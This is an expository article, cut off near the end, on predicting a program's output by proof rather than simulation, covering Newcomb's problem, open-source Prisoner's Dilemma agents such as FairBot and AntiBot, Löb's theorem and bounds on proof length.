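# Predicting an agent's output by proof about its source code without executing it

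## Two ways to predict a program, and two questions about the second

A deterministic program's source code and input together determine what it will return, so anyone who has both can in principle predict its output. This matters in decision theory, the study of rational choice, because several of the field's best-known problems involve a predictor who forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast. When the agent is a program, the predictor can work from the agent's source code.

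A predictor can simulate a program by carrying out its steps, on the same machine or another, and reading off the result. It can also prove a theorem about the result. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 and returns "yes" if the total is even and "no" if it is odd. A simulation performs about a million additions. Someone who knows that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 can get 500,000,500,000 in a single line, see that it is even, and conclude that the program returns "yes", even though the million additions were never performed. A predictor that searches for a formal proof of what a program outputs, and acts on what it finds, is a proof-based predictor.

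Such a predictor raises two philosophical questions. The first is whether what happens inside it makes it an instance of the agent, meaning a physical process that counts as running the agent's computation. The second is whether its prediction depends on the agent's choice, in whatever sense of "depend" a rational agent should care about. How much money the agent receives can depend on the answer to the second question.

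### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the predictor a record of 99% correct forecasts.

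Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. It weighs each outcome by the probability of the relevant state of the world, given the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S)

Here A is an act, the sum runs over the possible states S, and u(A, S) is the value of doing A in state S. With a 99% reliable predictor, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the evidential theorist takes one box.

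Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. In one common version it replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) · u(A, S)

A > S means "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the act does not cause the prediction, so the probability q that the box is full is the same whichever act one supposes. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. The causal theorist therefore takes both boxes, whatever the value of q.

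The two theories can recommend different choices even when the predictor is far from perfect. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calculates that they conflict once the agent puts the predictor's average reliability above 0.5005, if value is proportional to money. Non-specialists also disagree about the problem. In 1974 the *Scientific American* columnist Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's review of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve it. Eighty-nine favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Most of the rest thought the set-up impossible or contradictory, and five proposed to cheat.

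In the same column, Nozick explains why he does not think a correlation is enough to justify one-boxing. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of a hereditary disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards a scholarly life. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing academia would be evidence that he carries the gene, so he considers baseball instead. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice changes the son's estimate of who his father is without changing who his father is. Anyone who one-boxes therefore needs to explain how a prediction differs from a gene. But Nozick also cautions that a clear case does not by itself decide a hard one, because whatever makes the second case harder might also be a reason to decide it differently.

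### Predicting a choice without running the chooser

The gene in Nozick's story covaries with the son's choice, but it does not go through his deliberations. The philosopher William MacAskill lists other prediction methods like this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. For example, Scots might tend to one-box and the English to two-box, so the predictor could look up the agent's nationality, or it might have a record of how the agent acted before. In a Newcomb problem, the predictor only needs to do better than chance, and it can do that using a record of past behaviour, without containing anything that resembles the agent's reasoning. So successful prediction does not seem enough to make the predictor an instance.

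Whether a forecast based on nationality depends on the agent's choice is a separate question, and decision theorists disagree about it. Evidential theorists consider only the correlation between the forecast and the choice, which causal theorists disregard. Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a rival to both theories, give weight to the correlation when the predictor has modelled the agent's decision procedure, but not when the link is merely statistical. MacAskill replies that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction.

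The answers to the two questions can also differ in the opposite way. A predictor could run the agent's code to the end, discard the result and decide by coin toss whether to fill the box. The agent's computation would certainly have occurred inside this predictor, but the contents of the box wouldn't depend on what the agent chooses.

A proof-based predictor is harder to classify than any of these. It reasons from the code that will produce the choice, which is much more informative than a nationality or a track record, but it may never run that code.

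### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In Newcomb's problem, one party predicts and the other chooses, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, each player does both. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the payoffs below, with Player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
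|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, but two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) requires only that, whatever the exact numbers, defecting against a cooperator has the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. In the ordinary game, played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their choice alone.

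Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it picks an action. The payoffs are the same, and the game is still played only once. The simplest program to exploit this access is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player has a reason to switch to a different program, because whoever did would face defection and earn at most 1. But this cooperation is brittle, because, as Critch points out about the same program under another name, adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect.

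A more flexible program has to base its action on what the opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written, and it can predict that in either of the two ways. Some of the programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) run the opponent's code and respond to the result. FairBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and cooperates exactly when it finds one.

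Lewis argued that the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In the table, the other player's cooperation adds 2 to one's payoff, like the million in the opaque box, and one's own defection adds 1, like the thousand in the clear box. If the players are psychological twins who reason alike, each choice is strong evidence about the other. Evidential decision theory then recommends cooperation, while causal decision theory recommends defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) draws the same analogy for the version in which players exchange source code. In that version, a player can inspect the opponent's code instead of relying on a vague likeness between them.

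### Formal systems, soundness and the symbol □

What a proof-based predictor can find out depends on its formal system, a fixed set of axioms and inference rules in which a machine can check proofs. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. Much of the literature uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can describe programs because one can code a program's text as a number and describe its workings as operations on numbers. "This program returns C" then becomes a sentence of arithmetic.

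CooperateBot is a program that ignores its opponent and always returns C. For any opponent X, PA proves that CooperateBot(X) = C. Critch remarks that the proof is very short, as one would expect for a program with a single instruction.

A predictor who finds a proof that a program returns C can rely on it only if the formal system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Consistency is a weaker property, requiring only that the system never prove both a sentence and its negation. Every sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may prove falsehoods. For example, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a system that is consistent but not sound.

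Proofs are finite texts, so they can be coded as numbers just as programs can. For any sentence p, there is therefore an arithmetical sentence stating that some number codes a proof of p. Logicians write this sentence as □p and read it as "p is provable". *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes □p from "PA proves p", which is a claim a mathematician makes about PA from outside. □p is a sentence of arithmetic and can itself appear as a line in a PA proof. Programs that reason about what other programs can prove need sentences of this kind.

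The difference has practical effects even for very simple programs. DefectBot always returns D, and PA proves that it does. If PA is consistent, it has no proof that DefectBot returns C, because the two proofs together would give a contradiction. But PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this sort. Barasz and colleagues note that PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, does prove ¬□[DefectBot(X) = C], which means that no PA proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists. A predictor confined to PA can thus prove what DefectBot does but cannot prove that a search for a proof of the opposite will fail.

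### Why simulation seems to answer both questions

Lewis called simulation the potentially predictive process "par excellence". To predict whether someone will take the thousand, one puts a replica of the person in a replica of the predicament and watches. Lewis allowed the replica to be a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper. He then set aside predictive processes other than simulation, "if such there be", and a proof about source code looks like one of these.

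A predictor that simulates a program exactly goes through the same execution trace as the agent, meaning the same complete sequence of states from start to output. It is therefore natural to call the predictor an instance of the agent. The prediction then also seems to depend on the agent's choice, because any consideration that moves the agent towards taking one box moves the simulation in the same way, so the agent appears to make a single choice in two places.

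Some writers use this to defend one-boxing on causal grounds. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe an agent who cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Lewis, however, recommended taking the thousand no matter how alike the agent and its replica are, since neither can affect the other. So even for simulation, the answer about dependence is less secure than the answer about instances.

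Prediction by proof removes the second run of the agent's program. Duclaux and colleagues observe that a successful simulation is itself a concrete computational proof of what a program does, so the line between the two methods is not perfectly sharp. But a proof need not be a simulation. For example, a formula gives the sum of the first million numbers without adding them one by one. A proof about an agent may be a short list of sentences in an order that matches nothing in the agent's own processing, so it is no longer obvious where a second choice would take place. Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, would still say there is one, since he counts anything that suffices to predict a person as a copy of that person.

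Yudkowsky and Soares instead think a prediction can depend on the agent's decision function if the predictor contains an accurate representation of that function, even if it does not literally implement it. They compare the agent and predictor to two calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe. Given 6288 + 1048, both display 7336. Neither display causes the other, and they agree because the sum has only one answer. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence". A plainer name is logical dependence, since choice and prediction are linked by the same mathematical fact that fixes both, with no causal path from one to the other.

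Newcomb raised a difficulty that bears on this idea. Suppose the predictor writes a number on a slip in the opaque box, and the agent gets the million only if the number is prime. How could anyone's choice determine whether a number is prime? Nozick answered, on behalf of those who believe in backward causation, that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote, not whether that number is prime. That answer is harder to give when the predictor works by proof. Once the agent's code is fixed, whether PA contains a proof that the code one-boxes is as much a matter of arithmetic as whether a given number is prime, and the predictor fills the box according to the proof it finds.

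## How a proof settles what a program will output

If a program halts, a predictor that has simulated it can turn the execution trace into a proof of its output. PA can describe the machine's state at any moment, with sentences such as "after 12 steps, the machine is at line 3 and its memory holds the number 7". The proof contains one such sentence for each step. The first sentence describes the program and its input, and each later sentence follows from the one before it by the machine's fixed rules of operation. PA is strong enough to verify each application of those rules. The last sentence describes a machine that has halted with, say, C as its output. PA therefore proves the output of every program that halts, even when nobody has a better method than running the program and recording each step.

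Suppose a program sets a counter to 0, adds 1 until the counter reaches some limit, and then returns C if the counter is even and D if it is odd. With a limit of 4, the proof starts from 0 and derives the counter values 1, 2, 3 and 4, each from the one before. Since 4 is even, it follows that the program returns C.

Proofs of this kind grow faster than the running time. Suppose a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one cell at a time on a long tape, runs for N steps. A proof with one sentence per step has N sentences, but the number of symbols matters more because it determines how long it takes to check the proof or to find it by exhaustive search. After t steps the machine may have written on as many as t cells, so a full description of the tape can take about t symbols. Over N steps this adds up to about N²/2 symbols, before counting the lines that justify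 each step. At that rate, a run of a million steps would give a proof of at least half a trillion symbols. The exact rate of growth depends on the details of the formal system, but it is probably polynomial, meaning that some fixed power of N bounds it.

Many proofs about programs do not correspond to any run, although Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and provability "two sides of the same coin". Their programming language for agents has one instruction for running an opponent and another for searching for proofs about it.

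### Proving the output without the run

Now raise the limit in the counting program to 10^100, a 1 followed by a hundred zeros:

```
n = 0
while n < 10^100:
    n = n + 1
if n is even: return C
else: return D
```

The usual way to reason about a loop is to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here "n ≤ 10^100" is an invariant, and the output follows from it in five steps:

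1. At the start n = 0, so n ≤ 10^100.
2. If the program goes round the loop again, then n < 10^100. Since n is a whole number, n + 1 ≤ 10^100, so the invariant still holds after the addition.
3. Each pass adds 1 to n, and n never exceeds 10^100, so the loop must end.
4. The loop ends only when n is not less than 10^100. Together with the invariant, this gives n = 10^100.
5. 10^100 = 2 × (5 × 10^99), which is even, so the program returns C.

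Running the program would take 10^100 passes through the loop. A computer that completed 10^18 passes per second would need 10^82 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Writing out the trace as a proof is also impossible, because it would have at least 10^100 lines and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Almost all of the saving comes from step 2, which covers every pass at once. It relies on PA's induction axioms, which state that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The proof therefore doesn't have to treat each pass separately.

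The proof also barely lengthens as the limit grows. One can prove that the program stops with n = L for every limit L, then substitute a particular number for L. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, points out for a different family of statements that proving an instance of a general theorem takes little more than writing the number in binary. The number 10^100 has 333 binary digits and 10^200 has 665, so squaring the limit only about doubles the number of digits.

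A proof can differ even more from the execution it predicts. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study DupocBot, a FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k symbols, and its mirror image, CupodBot, which looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects and cooperates if it finds none. Running a match between them would require checking every string of up to k symbols. With an alphabet of 100 symbols and k = 1,000, there are more than 10^2000 such strings. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but left the question open.

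Duclaux and colleagues settle the match between DupocBot and CupodBot for a formal system they define, which adds to PA an axiom that one of C and D is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping C and D throughout any proof in this system gives another proof of the same length, and swapping them in the programs turns each program's code into the other's. Swapping the letters throughout the match therefore makes the programs trade places and reverses each action. The result is still the same match, so the two programs must have played opposite actions. If DupocBot had cooperated, it would have needed a proof that CupodBot cooperates. But CupodBot would have defected, and a sound system cannot prove a falsehood. Therefore DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

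This argument uses a symmetry of the whole system and doesn't trace any step of either search. It depends on the details of the system. Critch and colleagues had considered a similar argument and rejected it for their setting, because exchanging C and D in the agents' code would not exchange them inside the procedure that checks proofs.

### Between a trace and a shortcut

Many ways of reasoning about code fall between a full trace and a five-line argument. Symbolic execution, a standard technique for testing software, follows a program's instructions in order but uses symbols in place of particular values. Suppose an agent takes the length L of its opponent's code, doubles it, adds 6 and returns C if the result is even. Symbolic execution gives L, then 2L, then 2L + 6, which is even for every L, so a single pass through the instructions shows that the agent returns C against every possible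 opponent. When the program branches, the method follows each branch separately and records the condition that leads to it. Thirty successive, independent two-way branches give about a billion paths, so branching can remove the method's advantage.

A predictor can also skip work that doesn't affect the output. Imagine an agent that plays ten million games of chess against itself, records the results in a log file, and then returns C if its opponent's code is shorter than 1,000 characters. Once the predictor has established that the games end and that no later instruction reads the log, it can run only the last line. Or it can replace one part of a program with a theorem, such as the formula for the sum of the first n numbers, and run the rest step by step. Such a predictor goes through only some of the agent's states, so it is unclear whether this counts as running the agent.

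Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, compare how much computation it takes to simulate elementary cellular automata and to calculate their output directly. These automata are very simple programs that generate rows of black and white cells. Each cell's colour depends only on the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. If the starting row has a single black cell, at most 2n + 1 cells in row n can differ from the background, so simulating n rows takes at most about n² updates. The table shows how the computation needed for each method grows with n, ignoring constant factors.

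| Rule | Simulating the first n rows | Calculating row n directly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | n | constant |
| 158 | n² | n |
| 30 and 110 | n² | no faster method known |

Rule 4 leaves a single black cell in place for ever, so nothing needs calculating. Rule 158 produces a large but regular pattern. In every even-numbered row, three black cells and a white one repeat from left to right, with one more black cell at the end. Suppose an agent's action depends on the colour of the middle cell of row 1,000,000. Simulating the automaton would take about a trillion updates, but the repeating pattern gives the colour without simulation. The middle cell is number 1,000,001 from the left, and dividing that number by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so the cell is black. Rule 30 and Rule 110 are just as easy to state, but no one has found a comparable regularity in them. Rule 110 can carry out any computation,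 given a suitable starting row.

### When there may be no shortcut

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. This sets one limit on prediction by proof. Zwirn and Delahaye note that, as a consequence, every formal system has some program that never halts but that the system cannot prove never halts. Suppose a sound system could prove this for every program that never halts. We could then run any given program while searching for a proof that it never halts. Either the program would stop or we would find the proof, so we could decide whether any program halts, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

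This limit applies only to programs that run forever. An agent that always returns an answer has a finite trace, so a proof of its output always exists. For such an agent, the important questions are how much computation the proof takes and whether a predictor can avoid retracing the agent's steps.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that for most systems, the only way to know the state after n steps is to go through all n of them. He called this computational irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye argue that the literal version of this idea is too strict, because another program might go through slightly altered versions of the same states and correct the difference at the end. That program would avoid the original's exact states, but it would not be a shortcut.

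Their definition allows for this. Let f be a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. An enumerating machine for f calculates f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n). Let T(n) be the time that the most efficient enumerating machine takes. Another machine "approximates" it if, on the way to its answer for n, it writes down data r₁, r₂ and so on, in order, from which one fixed program can recover f(1), f(2) and so on. Each recovery must be much quicker than an average step of the enumeration. In symbols, recovering f(n) must take a time F(n) with

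F(n) = o(T(n)/n),

meaning that F(n) becomes negligible compared with T(n)/n as n grows. The function f is irreducible if every machine that calculates f(n) for all n is an approximation in this sense.

Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that no machine can calculate an irreducible function faster than the best enumerating machine, apart from a constant factor. Any machine that calculates the function is an approximation, so adding the recovery steps turns it into an enumerating machine that takes almost exactly as long. That machine can't be faster than the best enumerating machine, so the original can't be either.

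The definition also applies to proof-based predictors, because a machine that finds f(n) for every n by searching for proofs still calculates f. If f is irreducible, the machine must at some point write down data from which the agent's successive results are easy to recover. The predictor would then have gone through approximately the same steps as the agent.

Even so, a predictor in Newcomb's problem may not have to retrace the agent's steps. Irreducibility is a property of functions with infinitely many inputs. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for a single finite result is always one that simply prints it. A predictor that faces one agent on one occasion needs only a single answer, and a function can be irreducible even though many of its individual values are easy to prove. The theorem also doesn't apply to a predictor that only checks a proof supplied by someone else,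 because that predictor starts with more than the number n.

It is also hard to prove that a particular program is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye list some candidates, including Rule 30, Rule 110 and the function that gives the nth prime number, but they leave open the problem of proving that any explicit object satisfies their definition. Twelve years later, *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still described the irreducibility of Rule 110 as yet to be demonstrated. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) also mentions a result by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that irreducibility depends on how one represents the problem.

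A universal Turing machine can run any program from a description of it. Zwirn and Delahaye show that nobody can speed up such a machine by more than a factor of roughly log² n, so no predictor has a large shortcut for every program. The theorem doesn't identify which programs lack a large shortcut.

### A program that does the opposite of what it proves

Even if a short proof exists, a predictor has to find it. In the simplest procedure, which Critch and colleagues write out in code, the predictor goes through all strings in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a proof of the desired statement. According to *proving peano arithmetic partially consistent* (2017), checking a single candidate takes time nearly proportional to its length t, whereas checking every candidate up to that length takes time c^t for some constant c. The search time also depends heavily on the order in which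 candidates are checked. Critch and colleagues remark that if the right proof came first, the search would take a tiny fraction of a second.

A predictor that must eventually act therefore needs a limit on the length of the proofs it considers, and its prediction can change with that limit. Critch and colleagues give the example of CupodBot playing DefectBot. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cannot find a proof that DefectBot defects, because no such proof is that short, so it cooperates and gets exploited. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

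Some programs defeat any predictor with a given budget, however well it searches. Duclaux and colleagues construct one called AntiBot, which can search for proofs about itself because a program can contain instructions for reconstructing its own code. When AntiBot plays against a copy of itself, it looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

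If the sentence φ, "AntiBot defects against AntiBot", had a proof of at most k symbols, AntiBot's search would find it and AntiBot would cooperate. But the formal system is sound, so φ would be true and AntiBot would defect. A deterministic program returns only one action, so φ has no such proof. AntiBot's search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, which makes φ true.

The argument in the last paragraph can prove what AntiBot does, even though the formal system has no proof of it within k symbols, because the argument assumes that the system is sound, which the system cannot prove about itself. The system does have a longer proof that AntiBot defects, which writes out the trace of AntiBot's failed search and checks each candidate in turn. PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, proves the same thing in a few lines for any k. If AntiBot found a PA proof that it defects, it would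 cooperate, and the trace of its run would give a PA proof that it cooperates, so PA would be inconsistent. AntiBot is therefore unpredictable only to predictors that use its formal system and are limited to proofs of at most k symbols.

Without a budget, the same trick produces a program that PA can never predict. Suppose a program searches all PA proofs for one that it returns C or one that it returns D, and returns the other letter as soon as it finds either. If it found a proof that it returns C, it would return D, and its trace would give a PA proof that it returns D, so PA would be inconsistent. The same goes for a proof that it returns D. So if PA is consistent, the program never halts.

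However, PA cannot prove that the program never halts. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if PA were inconsistent, the program would eventually find one of the proofs it searches for and halt. PA can prove this implication. A PA proof that the program never halts would therefore lead to a PA proof that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

### Proving that a search has failed

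Duclaux and colleagues introduce AntiBot to show that proving a search failed can take more symbols than the search's own budget. Suppose that whenever a program's search with a budget of k failed, the formal system could prove within k symbols that the program takes its default action. AntiBot's search fails, so there would be a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects. No such proof exists, so the supposition is false.

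A successful proof search is much easier to certify than a failed one, because one can exhibit the proof and check it. *Goedel's Second*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, assumes that if a system proves a sentence in n symbols, it can prove in at most hn symbols that it has done so, where h is a constant that depends on the system. Certifying a failure directly requires ruling out every candidate proof, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length limit.

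Logicians have studied how long a certificate of a failed search must be through statements about consistency. Let Con(n) be the sentence stating that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If the system had a short proof of a contradiction, it could prove any sentence in a few more lines, and no search with a slightly larger budget would fail. So a certificate that some search with a budget of k failed gives a proof of Con(n) for some n only a little smaller than k. Any minimum length for proofs of Con(n) therefore also applies to certificates of failure.

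For each particular n, a consistent system such as PA can prove Con(n), because it's a finite check. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. Pudlák explains that the argument adapts Gödel's. It starts from a sentence δ(n) that is equivalent to "δ(n) has no proof of at most n symbols". If δ(n) had such a proof, it would be false, so it has none and is true. AntiBot's φ is a sentence of the same kind, since AntiBot defects exactly when φ has no proof of at most k symbols. If there were a proof of δ(n) that short, the system could verify it, refute δ(n), and derive a contradiction of length polynomial in n. The system can therefore derive δ(n) from Con(m), where m is some power of n. If Con(m) had an extremely short proof, δ(n) would then have a proof of at most n symbols, which is impossible. The exponent ε comes from the relation between m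 and n.

*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) shows that Gödel's second theorem follows from Friedman's bound. If a system could prove its own consistency, it could prove each Con(n) by substituting n, which takes only about log n symbols. For large n, that is fewer than the bound requires.

Pudlák showed that there is also an upper bound. For a wide class of systems, including PA, the shortest proof of Con(n) has length at most polynomial in n. A text of n symbols can only contain sentences of limited complexity, and although PA can't define truth for all of its own sentences, it can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity. It can then show that the axioms of that complexity are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, so no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*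 (2017) notes that the number of potential proofs to check is exponential in n, so the polynomial-length proof is far shorter than one that goes through them all. One can therefore prove that a search for a contradiction fails without running the search.

A polynomial can still take enormous values. In *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, Chow (2018) asks how long it would take to prove in various systems that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 2^1000 symbols. If ε were as small as 1/10, Friedman's bound implies that a PA proof of this would need at least 2^100 (about 10^30) symbols.

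Neither bound shows whether a system can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem, and to their knowledge it is open. Pudlák reports an upper bound proportional to n for some systems that need only finitely many axioms and have an extra rule for naming objects already known to exist. PA is not one of these systems, because it needs infinitely many axioms. Also, a bound proportional to n would allow proofs of 5n symbols, which would not fit in a budget of n.

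The outcome of some matches depends on whether one program can prove that another's proof search fails. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called CupodTrollBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot's code is different, so anyone who trusts the formal system can see that CupodTrollBot's search fails and that it cooperates with DupocBot. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which requires proving that a search with a budget of k fails. If a short enough proof exists, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a short enough proof would also give a proof of Con(n) in about n symbols, for n close to k, so they cannot say which outcome occurs. In their main experiments they assume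 that DupocBot finds no proof, and they repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

The difficulty disappears if the predictor's axioms are stronger than those behind the search. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so by substitution it proves each Con(n) for PA in about log n symbols. PrudentBot, another agent by Barasz and colleagues, does one of its checks in PA+1 for this reason. In the opposite direction, Pudlák conjectures that if one system proves the consistency of another, the weaker system has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) for the stronger one. Proving this would also settle the open question of whether P = NP, by showing that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.

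## How two programs can predict each other without endless regress

CopyBot, a hypothetical program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, runs its opponent's code and copies the result. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, but against another CopyBot it never returns anything. The first CopyBot runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. Each run must wait for the run it started to finish, and this chain of runs has no end.

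A time limit stops the regress but doesn't produce a useful prediction. Suppose each CopyBot abandons its simulation after N steps and defects. Neither can finish simulating its twin within the limit. If the twin's run took T steps, simulating it would take at least T steps, and the CopyBot would need a few more to start the simulation and copy the result. But the two programs are identical, so the CopyBot's own run would also have to take exactly T steps, which is a contradiction. Both simulations therefore time out, and both programs defect. If CopyBots cooperated after a timeout instead, two of them would cooperate with each other, but any program could exploit them by running for N steps and then defecting.

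### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot avoids the regress because a proof that the opponent cooperates doesn't have to contain the opponent's run. In symbols, for any opponent X,

[FairBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]

This version of FairBot is an idealisation because it searches through proofs of any length, and no real program could finish that search when there is no proof to find. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

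When FairBot plays against itself, both programs find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The regress seems to return here because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen with a version that limits proof length. All of them either predicted defection at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Critch and colleagues later surveyed about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% expected the proof search to fail.

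The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.

The sentence □p → p means that if PA proves p, then p is true. Löb's theorem shows that PA proves this sentence only when it also proves p itself, even though anyone who believes that PA is sound believes the sentence for every p. For example, let p be 0 = 1. Then □p → p amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, and if PA proved that claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

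The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to its own provability. A standard construction provides, for any p, a sentence ψ for which PA proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → p)

Now suppose that PA proves □p → p. The argument then goes as follows, and PA proves every formula in it:

1. □ψ → □(□ψ → p). If ψ has a proof, so does anything PA can derive from ψ.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □p). This follows from line 1, because proofs of an implication and of its first half combine into a proof of its second half.
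3. □ψ → □□ψ. If a proof of ψ exists, PA can check it and so prove that it exists.
4. □ψ → □p, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □ψ → p, from line 4 and the supposition.
6. ψ, because line 5 is what ψ is equivalent to.
7. □ψ, because lines 1 to 6 amount to a proof of ψ.
8. p, from lines 5 and 7.

The circularity does no harm here. The argument never assumes ψ, and by line 6 it has proved ψ from the supposition alone.

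For two identical FairBots, let p be "FairBot(FairBot) = C". PA proves □p → p simply by reading FairBot's instructions, so by Löb's theorem it proves p. Barasz and colleagues also give a proof that doesn't rely on the two programs being identical. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A. These are the two programs' instructions: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
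2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), which combines the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both programs cooperate also yields a proof about each of them.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Only line 1 refers to what the programs do, and it describes their criteria for cooperating rather than their code. The two FairBots can therefore be written in different programming languages. They can even use different formal systems, as long as both systems include a common one that can prove line 1 and in which Löb's theorem holds. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA+1 and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and the two cooperate even though their formal systems contradict each other.

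The proof that FairBot finds also cannot be the trace of the search that finds it. Suppose a search goes through all strings in order of length, and the first proof it reaches has n symbols. Its trace has an entry for every shorter string. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are at least 100^(n−1) of those, far too many to list in n symbols. Even if a better search order put the right proof first, the trace would contain that proof and the steps that check it, so it would still be longer than the proof. This is an inference from how such searches work, not a published theorem.

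When the two FairBots are identical, both searches find the same proof, so neither program can be using a trace of the other's run as its proof. Such a trace would also prove the result, but it would be much longer, and the search stops before reaching it. Whether either program still counts as running the other depends on how one defines running a program.

### PrudentBot and the stronger system

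FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, because many things behave like CooperateBot without anyone feeling obliged to repay them. Their example is a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could have mutated and made the person much sicker, but the fact that it didn't is no reason to help it spread.

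Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates with X only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

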